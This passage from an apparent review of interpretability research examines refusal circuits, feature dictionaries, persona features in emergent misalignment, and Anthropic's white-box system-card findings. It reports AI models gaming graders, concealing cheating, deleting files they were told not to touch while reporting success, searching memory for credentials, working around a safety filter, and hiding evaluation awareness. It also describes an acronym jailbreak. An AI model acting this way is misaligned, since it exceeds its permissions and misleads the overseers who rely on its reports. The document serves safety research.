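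Haiku's refusals usually begin with "I", so the researchers traced refusal back from that word. In a direct request for instructions to make a bomb, the word "bomb" activates features for bombs and weapons. These features and the word "make" activate features for making a bomb and then features for requests about dangerous weapons. The dangerous-request features combine with features for a conversation between a user and an assistant to activate general "harmful request" and refusal features, which make the response more likely to begin with "I".

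The same structure appeared beyond this one prompt. Features for particular dangers, such as a backdoor in code, are active mostly in text like that used in pretraining. They feed general harmful-request features, which are active mostly in conversations with an assistant. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learns about many separate harms in pretraining and that fine-tuning connects them to a common refusal response. They also note that dictionaries trained only on pretraining text contained very few refusal features. This observation is weaker support, because a dictionary can learn only features that its training text activates, and ordinary web text contains few refusals.

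Several dozen features consistently influenced refusal across 200 varied harmful prompts, and they formed loose groups by meaning. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that refusal is more complicated than a single linear classifier, which they see as consistent with the cones that Wollschläger and colleagues found in models of up to 14 billion parameters. The result is also compatible with the success of single directions in small models if the features share a common core, as Joad and colleagues found in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B.

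Haiku also declines questions it cannot answer, but through a different mechanism, so replies that look like the same behaviour can have different causes. Features for the assistant's role activate "can't answer" features by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. When the researchers switched on the features for a known answer in a question about an unknown person, the model made up an answer.

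Tracing one jailbreak helps explain why Haiku sometimes refuses late, which a count of refusals cannot do. The prompt hides the word "bomb" in the first letters of a phrase and asks the model to assemble the word and explain how to make one. Haiku sometimes writes the word, begins to comply, and refuses only after its first sentence. The graph shows separate features promoting the separate letters, without any feature for the whole word, so nothing activates the harmful-request features before Haiku writes the word out, and they stay mostly inactive even then. When the researchers boosted a "make a bomb" feature at that point, to ten times its later value, the harmful-request features became active and the model could refuse at once. Boosting features for the word "bomb" alone never raised the chance of refusal above 6%.

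Arditi and colleagues' adversarial suffix had a similar effect in Qwen 1.8B, where the heads that normally feed the refusal direction attended to the suffix instead of the request. In both models, the attack left the refusal mechanism intact but kept the information it needed from reaching it. Two attacks on two models are too few to establish a general rule, but they suggest that defences in both large and small models may need to act earlier in the computation than the refusal direction.

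Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published come from those successes. The graphs also take attention patterns as given and don't explain them. In the jailbreak case, features marking a new sentence seemed to help the model start refusing. When the researchers suppressed these features with attention held fixed, the model mostly refused more directly, but when they let attention respond, it kept complying. An audit that relied only on the first experiment would therefore have reached the opposite conclusion about how these features affect refusal.

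In another experiment, the researchers examined a model that Marks and others had trained to exploit known flaws in the reward models used to train chatbots, and to hide that it was doing so. The transcoder, trained only on pretraining data, contained a feature for those flaws, because the model had been trained on fictional articles about them. The feature was active in all 100 short conversations, but in only one of the same messages without the conversation format. One of the flaws was a supposed preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Suppressing this feature and related ones reduced the probability of such a verse from about 48% to 12%. The researchers knew what goal to look for, so the result does not show that they would have found an unknown one. As with refusal, fine-tuning seems to have attached a concept from pretraining to the assistant's role.

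### Why feature dictionaries have to grow

A dictionary's size limits which concepts it can contain. Training favors features that reduce the reconstruction error, and a feature for a common concept can do so on more inputs than a feature for a rare one.

Suppose for simplicity that the rth most common concept appears once in every r tokens and that the dictionary learns the most common concepts first. A dictionary with one million features then includes concepts that appear at least once in a million tokens. A concept that appears once in ten million tokens needs a dictionary ten times as large. Many concepts that matter for safety, such as a particular method of sabotage, are probably rare in ordinary text.

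Researchers first trained SAEs on toy models and reached production models in 2024. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied them to Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-range model at the time. They trained three dictionaries on the middle layer, with 1, 4 and 34 million features, according to an online summary of the paper. Simon Willison's blog post on the paper quotes three features related to sycophancy: one for sycophantic praise, from the smallest dictionary, and two from the largest, for sarcastic praise and for empathy of the "yeah, me too" kind. Only an intervention on these features could show whether they also cause the model to flatter its users.

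OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens, as Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues report in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). Large dictionaries had been hard to train because accurate reconstruction had to be balanced against using few features, and because dead features, which never become active, wasted capacity. Gao and colleagues addressed the first problem by keeping only the k strongest features for each activation, in place of the usual penalty on active features. They also changed the training so that few features died even in the largest dictionaries. With these changes, they found regular scaling laws for dictionary size and sparsity.

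Such a law can help a developer decide how large a dictionary to train, but it doesn't guarantee that the dictionary includes a given concept. Reconstruction error is an average, and a missing feature that would be active once in ten million tokens hardly changes it. If auditors find no feature for deception in a model, the dictionary may be too small, or the concept may be in the part of the model's activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

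### Persona features behind emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is the best example of a safety finding that appears in both small and frontier models. Betley and others discovered that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), an OpenAI study, found the same effect after fine-tuning on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance. When asked how to make money quickly, one model trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank.

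To look for the cause, the researchers compared the model's features before and after fine-tuning, which they call model diffing. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o, using pretraining data. They then ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 test questions and calculated, for each feature i,

Δ_i = (average activation after fine-tuning) − (average activation before)

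The researchers took 1,000 of the features with the largest increases and steered the original GPT-4o with each one. They kept the ten that caused the most misaligned answers while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less.

The feature with the strongest effect, which the researchers call the "toxic persona" feature, is active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask a model to adopt a persona. Several others relate to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. Steering towards the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The suppression result is more convincing, because the researchers had picked the ten features for their ability to cause misalignment and so could expect a strong effect when steering towards them.

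Their explanation is that GPT-4o learned many personas from its pretraining text, including malicious ones. Strengthening a malicious persona makes bad advice more probable, which lowers the loss on the fine-tuning data, but it also makes the persona's other behaviors more likely. Some independent support comes from the reasoning model o3-mini, whose written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona" after reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers.

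No single feature explains the whole effect. Steering with the toxic persona feature produced more recommendations of illegal acts but no more factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature did produce factual errors. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched any one feature. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI say that deeper analysis, perhaps of circuits, may be needed to explain how the features interact.

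The toxic persona feature also worked as an early warning. When 5% of the fine-tuning data was incorrect, the feature was already clearly more active, though the model still scored 0% on the main misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared only when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was incorrect. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, which had become more deceptive but also scored 0% on the main misalignment test.

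The OpenAI researchers acknowledge that this was an easy audit. They already knew about the misbehaviour, could provoke it reliably, and were comparing a model with a briefly fine-tuned copy of itself. When they ranked the features by their activity on the fine-tuning data, without using the test questions, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100 of 2.1 million. An auditor could read through 100 features, but would still need a way to recognise which ones mattered.

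Turner and others reproduced emergent misalignment in open models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. According to the OpenAI team, a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, while 99% of its answers remained coherent. This rate cannot be compared with the GPT-4o rates to look for a trend across model sizes, because the OpenAI study used a stricter grader.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, applied SAE-based diffing to four open models. Fine-tuning strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, which largely matches the list from GPT-4o. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and returned misaligned models almost to normal. Fine-tuning also weakened features for safety and for the assistant's identity.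 OpenAI's procedure would have missed any such features because it ranked features by how much their activation increased.

Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents from an open pretraining corpus for text related to the features that caused misalignment, and repeatedly found stories of villains, domination and harmful agency. If the personas do come from such stories, models of every size that train on similar text should acquire them, and the finding should transfer across scales. The search shows that the documents resemble the features, but proving that they created the features would require training a model without those documents.

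A further objection is that researchers who start from a misaligned model will always find some feature that distinguishes it, and that this feature might be a product of the fine-tuning rather than the cause of the misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by extracting persona directions before any harmful fine-tuning and comparing their effects with those of random subspaces of the same dimension. The paper also cites work by Soligo and others in which separately fine-tuned models converged on nearly the same direction. This is evidence that the direction recurs across fine-tuning runs, but it doesn't show whether the direction recurs across model sizes, because directions can be compared this way only between models of the same width.

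*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes an alternative to the persona explanation, in which harmful fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep different personas distinct and stable. To test between the two explanations, the paper suggests adding a second fine-tuning objective that preserves the original model's answers when it plays various personas. If the assistant still became malicious, a change of persona would be enough to explain the effect without a collapse. The distinction matters for monitoring because a detector for one toxic persona might miss a more general breakdown.

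### Whether features recur across sizes and training runs

The GPT-4o study and the open-model study both report features that do the same things, which is Trott's minimum for calling two mechanisms the same. This is encouraging, but part of the agreement follows from the method. Both teams looked for features that control the same misbehaviour and then described them in words, and labels like "sarcasm" or "deception" are broad enough to cover quite different directions.

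The features found in a model depend on the dictionary as well as on the model. Barez and colleagues list instability across random seeds among the known failings of SAEs, along with duplicated features and feature splitting, in which one broad feature breaks into several narrow ones. Lindsey and colleagues found an example of splitting in Haiku, where one of the features for Texas is active specifically on text about its law and government. A researcher who finds a feature in one model but not in another therefore has to rule out that a second dictionary for the first model would also have lacked it.

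Lindsey and colleagues compared Haiku with a smaller Anthropic model by translating paragraphs and measuring the number of features active in both languages as a share of those active in either. Haiku had more overlap than the smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts, such as English and Chinese. The researchers take this as a sign that abstract features become more common with scale. However, a comparison of two models cannot separate the effect of size from that of training, and the features concern language in general rather than safety.

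Open collections of dictionaries now allow wider comparisons. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides SAEs and transcoders for every layer of Gemma 3 models with 270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 12 billion and 27 billion parameters, a hundredfold range. It also includes multi-layer dictionaries for tracing circuits, which earlier work at Anthropic had applied to closed models. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, every SAE trained on a base model has a version fine-tuned for the corresponding chat model. Researchers could use these pairs to check whether harmful-request features form during fine-tuning, or only seem to because the dictionary was never trained on conversations. Neuronpedia's online demonstration, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), lets users explore safety-relevant features in the 27B chat model.

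With these tools, a team could fine-tune all five sizes on the same bad advice and check whether a persona feature controls the result in each. The team would have to account for dictionary size, since a dictionary eight times the width of the residual stream has 9,216 features for Gemma 3 1B and 43,008 for the 27B model. If both models represent the same 20,000 concepts at the chosen layer, the smaller dictionary has room for fewer than half of them, while the larger one can hold them all and split many into narrower versions. A persona feature might then seem to emerge at 27B even though the 1B model represents the persona just as clearly. Training dictionaries of several sizes on each model would reveal this error, as would steering the 1B model with a difference in means computed from the persona's own text.

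## Reports on the internals of deployed frontier models

Anthropic publishes direct evidence about the internals of its closed models in system cards, which describe how it tested each major new model. Several recent cards have a white-box section on experiments in which researchers read or alter the model's activations. They use difference-in-means vectors, SAE features and steering, as outsiders do on small open models.

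### Steering against evaluation awareness

Since at least Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic has checked whether evaluation awareness distorts its safety tests by suppressing the model's internal representation of being tested and repeating the tests. If the model then behaves worse, its ordinary scores may overstate its safety.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, describes how the researchers built four vectors from contrasting prompts. The simplest, Testing vs. Conversation, comes from one pair of sentences. In one, the assistant is "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation with a user", and in the other it is having a conversation with a user. Two more average over varied system prompts that describe either an evaluation or ordinary use. The fourth contrasts a fictional scenario with a real one.

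The researchers subtracted each vector at every layer ℓ:

h′_ℓ = h_ℓ − 0.1·c·v_ℓ

where v_ℓ is the vector for that layer and c is one scaling factor for the whole model. They set c so that a strength of 1 corresponds to the average length of an activation at the middle layer. They chose 0.1 because it was roughly the highest strength that kept garbled or otherwise odd output negligible.

At a single layer, a strength of 0.1 would turn an activation by at most about 6 degrees. But the effect can add up across layers, because each subtraction stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it. If a 50-layer model subtracted the same vector at every layer and nothing cancelled it, the total would be five times the length of a middle-layer activation. The same nominal strength could therefore be a larger intervention in a deeper model, even though Anthropic scales it to the activations.

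The researchers measured behaviour with automated audits, in which one AI model plays the user, supplies any tool results, and tries to draw the target model into misbehaving. Another model then grades the conversation. In Opus 4.6, suppressing the Testing vs. Conversation vector made the model mention tests less often and behave worse. The other three vectors had much smaller effects, as did control vectors built from sentences unrelated to safety, such as ones about a train arriving at a station or leaving it.

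Anthropic repeated the experiment on an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, with three vectors that an automated pipeline had generated. They represented recognising a test, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. For Claude Opus 4.8, described in Anthropic's *System Card* (May 2026), the researchers kept the last two concepts and went back to Testing vs. Conversation for the first.

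| Model | Vectors that clearly worsened behaviour | Largest increases | Output quality at strength 0.1 | Control vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 1 of 4 | Helping with misuse, obeying harmful system prompts | Almost unaffected | Much smaller effects |
| Mythos Preview | 3 of 3 | Helping with misuse | Almost unaffected | Smaller or non-significant effects |
| Opus 4.8 | 3 of 3 | Helping with misuse, deception, unfaithful reasoning, omissions | Measurably worse | Smaller effects in the same direction, with one exception |

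The changes were moderate in absolute terms. Even with steering, Mythos Preview misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did without it, and no conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. In three tests of more serious misconduct, including a contrived scenario in which an AI agent could blackmail someone, Opus 4.6's rate of misconduct stayed near zero under every vector. Steering also didn't change its accuracy on two sets of biology questions, so the researchers found no sign that it had been deliberately underperforming on them.

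Anthropic acknowledges two possible explanations for the increase in help with misuse. The model may help more when it treats a request as real, in which case ordinary tests underestimate the risk. Or the model may recognise misuse partly by classifying a request as a possible test. It would then classify a real criminal's request the same way, and steering would remove a defence that works in deployment. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the second explanation should not be hard to test. One way would be to apply the vector to harmful requests from real users that the model normally refuses. If steering weakened those refusals as much as it does in the audits, that would support the second explanation.

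Steering had mostly made earlier models comply with requests they would normally refuse, but Opus 4.8 responded differently. In the scenarios where it got worse, the model often identified a problem while reasoning, then went ahead anyway or left the problem out of its final answer. Anthropic tentatively concludes that evaluation awareness makes the model somewhat more honest and thorough. A simpler possibility is that steering damaged the link between the model's reasoning and its answers, since the same vectors also lowered the general quality of its output.

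A strength that barely affected the output of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview degraded Opus 4.8's output, even though the developer used the same scaling rule each time. If a setting does not carry over between models that one company released within four months, there is little reason to expect a setting from an 8-billion-parameter model to work at frontier scale without recalibration.

### What the controls leave open

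The control vectors are meant to separate the effect of a vector's meaning from the effect of disturbing the model at all. In Opus 4.8 they also reduced talk of tests and increased misbehaviour, though generally by less than the evaluation vectors did. One control vector reduced talk of tests by about as much.

This weakens the causal argument based on steering. The argument is that the vector removes the model's belief that it is being tested, that the drop in talk of tests confirms the removal, and that the belief had therefore been preventing the misbehaviour. But if a vector unrelated to testing produces a similar drop, the drop doesn't confirm that the belief was removed. Steering may simply make the model reason less carefully. It would then comment less often on how artificial a scenario looks, and also miss more signs that a request is harmful.

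If an audit gave an average misbehaviour score of 2.0 without steering, 3.0 with an evaluation vector and 2.6 with a control vector about trains (invented figures), only 0.4 of the 1.0-point rise could be attributed to the concept of testing. Even this estimate depends on how typical the train vector is of control vectors. At least one control vector damaged Opus 4.8 so badly that Anthropic left it out of its comparison of output quality, so vectors applied at the same nominal strength can evidently disturb a model by very different amounts.

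All three evaluation vectors worsened the behaviour of Opus 4.8 more than any of the three controls did. If being an evaluation vector made no difference, this ordering would occur by chance once in 20 times. More control vectors would allow a stronger test; with ten, the same ordering would occur by chance once in 286 times. Auditing more conversations would make the estimate for each vector more precise, but it would not measure how much unrelated vectors differ from one another.

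The controls should also match the evaluation vectors in how much they degrade the output, not only in nominal strength. Some should relate to safety but not to tests, such as a vector for the difference between harmful and harmless requests. If suppressing that vector had the same effect, the experiment would have disrupted the model's recognition of harm. Researchers could also reverse the sign of the evaluation vectors to strengthen evaluation awareness. This should improve behaviour if the causal account is right, whereas general damage should make it worse in both directions. They could also lower the strength until the output is as good as normal and check whether any effect remains.

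The same doubt applies to Singh and Chaudhary's smaller models, which they steered without such controls. Part of the apparent trend with size could come from differences in how easily any vector disturbs a model's answers.

### Awareness that the model does not express

A model that stops mentioning tests can still recognise them. To look for unspoken recognition, Anthropic trains a version of the model to describe in words the content of the activation at a single token. The company calls this tool an activation verbaliser (originally an activation oracle). Unlike a probe, it does not need a list of concepts in advance, but its descriptions can include false details.

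Anthropic applied the tool to Opus 4.6 in the blackmail scenario, reading 50 random tokens from each response. Without steering, the model very often showed signs of recognising the test. Steering by subtracting Testing vs. Conversation almost eliminated spoken recognition, but unspoken recognition remained fairly common, so the near-zero blackmail rate under steering does not establish how the model would act if it believed the situation was real.

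The method probably overestimates how common unspoken recognition is. The researchers counted a response as aware if the tool's description of any of its 50 tokens suggested awareness. If the tool and the model grading its output together wrongly flagged 2% of tokens, and the errors were independent, 64% of responses would count as aware by mistake. The drop under steering is also ambiguous, because steering subtracts a testing vector from the same activations that the tool then reads. Measured awareness might therefore fall even if the model's later computation had not changed.

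For Mythos Preview, Anthropic compared audits with real use. After removing audits that openly mentioned evaluation, the researchers found evaluation awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns, mostly unspoken, and ambiguous signs of it in another 9.4%. In 465 real coding sessions by Anthropic staff, they found unspoken awareness in only seven of about 2,700 turns (0.3%), so the tool doesn't flag evaluation awareness everywhere. But the audits covered subjects such as suicide and nuclear material, while the real sessions were ordinary programming, and Anthropic concedes that false readings may be more common in tense conversations.

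The model's answers in those audits could look entirely natural. In one, Mythos Preview played a shopping assistant for an illegal online market and refused to help buy enriched uranium. Its written reasoning concerned nuclear proliferation, while the verbaliser's output described a safety evaluation with a manipulative user. A difference-in-means probe flagged the same conversation. But across all the audits the probe was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbaliser, so an outsider with only one of the two tools would have drawn different conclusions about the model.

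Unspoken awareness of being tested also had no obvious link to behaviour. It was especially common in some kinds of scenario, such as those in which the model faces shutdown, but Mythos Preview's alignment scores there were not visibly different. This comparison does not separate the effect of awareness from other differences between scenarios. Still, it does not support the idea that the model behaves well mainly because it recognises tests.

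The researchers tested whether the three evaluation vectors, used as probes on Opus 4.8, could distinguish audits from real coding sessions. Audits modelled on real sessions were much harder to detect than other audits. About 30% of them scored no higher than the median real session, compared with the 50% expected if the probes could not distinguish the two. Devbunova found with Llama 3.1 8B that such a probe can respond to the format of a prompt, and simulated sessions may differ from real ones in many small ways that the model never interprets as signs of a test.

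A related concern is that models learn during training to think about whoever will grade them. Anthropic used a newer verbaliser, part of what it calls a natural language autoencoder, on tens of thousands of reinforcement-learning episodes from Opus 4.8's training. In about 5% of episodes, the activations suggested thoughts about a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned. In 0.5%, the model seemed to be exploiting the grader, although some of those prompts mentioned grading.

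Anthropic suspects that 5% is too low, because the researchers read only 50 tokens per episode. But it could also be far too high, because if one flagged token is enough to count an episode, a false-positive rate of one in a thousand tokens would produce 4.9% by itself. The researchers have some confidence from earlier experiments that the descriptions are not simply made up, but they do not trust the method to give precise rates. They present the finding as a warning that reading a model's written reasoning may not be enough. In June, Anthropic again reported significant and partly unspoken awareness of tests and grading in Claude Mythos 5.

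### Emotion vectors and destructive actions

Anthropic tested whether emotion vectors are related to a model's preferences. An emotion vector is the difference between a model's activations on stories about characters who feel a given emotion and its activations on other stories. Anthropic gave the model pairs drawn from 64 activities, which ranged from being trusted with something important to helping to defraud elderly people. The more an activity activated vectors for pleasant emotions, the more the model tended to prefer it. Steering the model with an emotion vector while it read about an activity changed its preference for that activity.

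Early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes took destructive steps while programming, such as deleting files the user had not asked them to delete or overwriting a colleague's work. Anthropic cut real transcripts off just before such a step and had the model continue from there many times while steering it with emotion vectors, SAE features and persona vectors. A persona vector represents a personality trait, and researchers compute it from the activations of a model prompted to act out different personalities.

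Steering Mythos Preview towards "peaceful" and "relaxed" made it deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Steering it towards frustration or paranoia, or with vectors for perfectionist, cautious and analytical personas, made it deliberate more and take fewer destructive actions. Anthropic suspects that pleasant emotions push the model to act at once, while unpleasant ones make it stop and think.

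This experiment controls for general disruption from steering better than the evaluation-awareness experiment does, because the researchers steered in both directions along each vector and reported the difference. If steering in either direction raised destructive actions equally just by disrupting the model, the increases would cancel. Unsteered transcripts showed the same pattern. Pleasant-emotion vectors were more active before destructive steps than before the model paused to think in otherwise similar transcripts, and unpleasant-emotion and caution vectors were less active.

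The evidence still has weaknesses. The three groups of vectors came from a large panel of candidates, and a search through many candidates will find some that seem to work by luck. The agreement with unsteered transcripts makes luck less likely but does not confirm Anthropic's psychological explanation. The experiments also used a version of the model in which the destructive behaviour was more pronounced than in the released version.

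A developer who strengthened the calm vector to get a safer programming agent would have made Mythos Preview more destructive, so nobody could have chosen the right vector for this problem from its name. The Mythos Preview results include no smaller model, so it is unknown whether calm has the same effect in a model that already deliberates less.

### Features that suppress the behaviour they represent

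Some SAE features had even less predictable effects. In one session, Mythos Preview lacked the credentials it needed to finish a task and searched for them in the memory of a running program. A feature for unsafe and risky code was active during the search. Anthropic found that amplifying this feature strongly suppressed the search rather than encouraging it, because the model stopped, called the task unsafe and refused. Suppressing the feature also reduced the search, because the model never considered looking in memory and worked on the task by ordinary means.

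In some other scenarios, moderate amplification increased the bad behaviour and stronger amplification reduced it. Anthropic's explanation is that such a feature represents both the forbidden action and its wrongness. On this account, moderate amplification primes the action, while stronger amplification triggers refusal. The ten emotion vectors most similar to the risky-code feature support this explanation, since they all represented unpleasant, intense emotions such as disgust and rage, but the cosine similarities were weak, at most 0.13.

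This makes it harder to carry a steering strength from one model to another. If two models share such a feature but its effect changes from encouragement to refusal at different strengths, the same steering strength could make one model safer and the other more dangerous. The finding also limits what researchers can conclude from reversing the sign, since here steering in either direction reduced the behaviour, and general damage was not the cause.

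Training can also change a feature's effect. When the researchers compared Mythos Preview at several stages of post-training, individual features often had different effects at different stages. Changes in how active a feature was did not clearly match changes in behaviour. Searching the training data for phrases and commands typical of the misbehaviour sometimes explained more than the internal analysis did. Some of the unwanted behaviour apparently came from training examples that directly rewarded very similar behaviour.

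### Features as monitors during training

Monitoring features has proved easier to use in practice than steering with them. During the training of Mythos Preview, Anthropic monitored SAE features for concepts such as deception, cheating and distress. The features came from a layer about two thirds of the way through the network. The system flagged a transcript whenever a feature's highest activation in it reached the top 1% of a reference set. A Claude-based pipeline grouped and filtered the results, and people reviewed the most worrying ones.

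In one flagged transcript, a feature for strategic manipulation was active as the model searched the file system for the criteria it would be scored on. In another, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead, and a feature for guilt over wrongdoing became active. The researchers sometimes fixed problems they found with the monitor, but they never trained the model directly on the feature activations. Doing so could teach a model to avoid the monitored activations while keeping the behaviour.

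Features can help to distinguish an accident from deception. An early version of Mythos Preview was told not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. Its search was too broad and returned the answer anyway. No worrying features were active when the model wrote the search. Features for cheating became active once it had seen the answer, and features for avoiding suspicion became active when it widened its margin of error to look less suspicious. In this case the model's written reasoning was already incriminating, since it described aiming for a range that was "tight but not implausibly tight".

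Feature labels can mislead when nobody checks them against other evidence. In another session, a safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script, so the model left the setting out and added a comment telling the user to supply it later. The verbaliser's descriptions suggested that the model considered this workaround legitimate, although features for evasion and secrecy were active, which looks like deliberate concealment. Anthropic concludes that the features tracked the act of getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong.

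The tools can also disagree because one of them cannot represent the relevant concept. Mythos Preview once deleted a test file it had been told not to modify, then reported success without mentioning the deletion. The verbaliser found thoughts about a grader at about 10% of tokens, but no SAE feature for graders was active. Anthropic suspects that the SAE's dictionary was too small to include one.

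For Opus 4.8, Anthropic also ran the process in reverse, giving a Claude-based investigator transcripts of bad behaviour and interpretability tools to look for activations that contradicted the model's stated reasoning. The most notable pattern was activations that appeared to represent the model's answer as wrong. In one case, the model described an image that nobody had attached while a feature for missing attachments was active. These cases illustrate what the method can find, but measuring its error rate would require running the same investigator on honest transcripts and counting how often it reported dishonesty.

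Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to trace refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Anthropic has also used them to study a larger model, Opus 4.6. During training, Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out that the answer to a geometry problem was 24 but kept writing 48, which the training data had wrongly rewarded, with growing signs of distress. Anthropic traced the answer to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model read the question, which suggests that the model had memorised the wrong answer. The researchers could check the graph against an independent explanation because they knew about the faulty label, but few safety questions allow such a check.

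### What outsiders can and cannot conclude

These results show that the methods run on frontier models and can change their behaviour, but they are much weaker evidence about the effect of size. The white-box sections describe positions as a middle layer or a fraction of the network's depth, without giving layer or parameter counts. Release dates can't substitute for those counts, because Opus 4.8 came out after Mythos Preview but is less capable. Model names can also mislead, as Mowshowitz points out in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are one underlying model with different safeguards, so comparing them would reveal nothing about scale.

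The researchers came closest to repeating a measurement when they suppressed the Testing vs. Conversation vector in both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, which worsened behaviour in both models. But the audits had changed between the two tests, the Opus 4.8 scenarios contained more talk of tests than usual, and steering with the vector damaged Opus 4.8's output, so the difference between the two results cannot be attributed to the models alone. Anthropic also compared the steered models with other, unsteered Claude models. This gives a reference point for the amount of misbehaviour, but it does not show whether a smaller Claude would respond to the same vector in the same way.

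Many of the experiments also used earlier versions of the models. Anthropic expects its measurements of evaluation awareness in Opus 4.8 to be representative of the final model, and they may be. But when Anthropic studied Mythos Preview, it found that the effects of features often change during post-training, so the final model needs to be tested separately.

Claude models take part in nearly every stage of this research. They conduct the audits, grade the conversations, sort the flagged transcripts and judge the verbaliser's descriptions. Mythos Preview was one of the two models that conducted and scored the main audits of Mythos Preview. If related models share a blind spot, their agreement adds little evidence. People review the most worrying cases, which helps catch false alarms but not behaviour the graders never flagged.

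Anthropic is assessing its own product, so it has an interest in a reassuring result. It has still published several findings that weaken its conclusions, including the control vector that behaved like an evaluation vector, the noisy probe and the damage to Opus 4.8's output. Publishing them makes the reports more credible, but outsiders still depend on the company's choice of what to measure and which examples to print.

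Outsiders can use open models to check some of the work. Anthropic has published both sentences behind Testing vs. Conversation, an example of a control pair and the rule for setting the strength. A team could apply them to every size of Gemma 3, add several dozen control vectors and measure output quality each time. The results would show whether a strength of 0.1 at every layer does more damage in deeper models, and whether sentences about trains change a model's behaviour as much as sentences about tests. They would not verify any figure for Claude.

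## Extrapolating from small models: what can be predicted and what can go wrong

The best-tested relationship between model size and an internal safety method is the scaling law that Wu and Wei fitted to the error of safety probes. The largest model they probed has 72 billion parameters, so the law's predictions for frontier models are extrapolated rather than measured.

### A projection to one trillion parameters

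For truth judgement in Qwen2.5, the fitted constants to three digits are A = 0.147 and α = 0.216. A model with one trillion parameters has N = 1,000, so

E(1,000) = 0.147 × 1,000^(−0.216) = 0.147 × 0.225 = 0.033

which is an AUROC of 0.967. Another way to project is to start from the error measured at 72B, which was 0.056, and apply the slopes of the other families. One trillion parameters is 3.8 doublings from there. If each doubling multiplies the error by 0.76, as in Qwen3.5, the result is about 0.02. If it multiplies the error by 0.93, as in Ministral 3, the result is about 0.04.

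The task makes an even larger difference. The table applies the Qwen2.5 constants for each of the six datasets.

| Task | Error from the law at 72B | Projected error at one trillion |
|---|---|---|
| General harm | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| Sycophancy | 0.020 | 0.007 |
| Prompt injection | 0.041 | 0.025 |
| Truth judgement | 0.058 | 0.033 |
| Jailbreak | 0.071 | 0.041 |
| Policy violation | 0.064 | 0.042 |

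Wu and Wei tested their law over a wider gap in model size than this one, from 3B to 72B. With the most labels, its predictions for the 32B and 72B models were off by a median of 0.010. That would be almost a third of the projected error for truth judgement and three times the projected error for general harm.

An error as low as 0.003 depends on the labels as much as on the model. If 1% of the labels in each class were wrong, a probe that always recognised real harm would still have an error of 0.01. When Wu and Wei had a model check the general-harm dataset, it flagged 5.26% of the pairs as doubtful, mostly because the harmful request seemed too mild or unclear. They fitted curves that level off at a minimum error and found no minimum above 0.002, but the fits only cover models up to 72B.

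The projection assumes a million labels. According to the label law, 10,000 would do nearly as well on a trillion-parameter model, with an error of 0.038 for truth judgement. That figure is less reliable because the laws were much worse at predicting errors for small numbers of labels.

### Why the AUROC is not enough

Even with a correct projection of a monitor's AUROC, a developer would not know how many harmful requests the monitor will miss. AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a monitor in use has one threshold, usually set to keep false alarms rare. The three invented monitors below each have an AUROC of 0.967 and a threshold that gives false alarms on 1% of harmless requests.

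| How the scores overlap | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|
| 6.6% of harmful requests score like harmless ones, and the rest score above every harmless one | 6.5% |
| Both groups follow bell curves of equal width | 39% |
| 3.3% of harmless requests score above every harmful one, and the rest score below | 100% |

In the last case, only harmless requests set off the alarm. A mild form of this problem is realistic. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that requests for help with cyberattacks, which Google DeepMind's probes are meant to detect, closely resemble common and valuable requests from people defending their own systems.

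Stricter thresholds make the difference larger. If false alarms are limited to 0.1% of harmless requests, the monitor with bell-shaped scores misses 69% of harmful requests, while the first monitor still misses under 7%.

Wu and Wei's versions of the law for missed detections avoid this problem, but each false-alarm rate needed its own constants. Wu and Wei also reported only how well the curves fit the data, not how well they predicted a larger model's results.

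### Reasoning before the answer

Frontier models differ from small chat models in more than size. For example, they usually write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer, so that text becomes part of the input that determines whether they refuse.

Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, studied this in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning written by its larger R1 model. They computed a refusal direction as a difference in means and steered against it on harmful requests that the model normally refuses. What they varied was the reasoning:

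- With the model's original reasoning left in place, steering reversed fewer than half of the refusals.
- With the reasoning removed, it reversed a clear majority.
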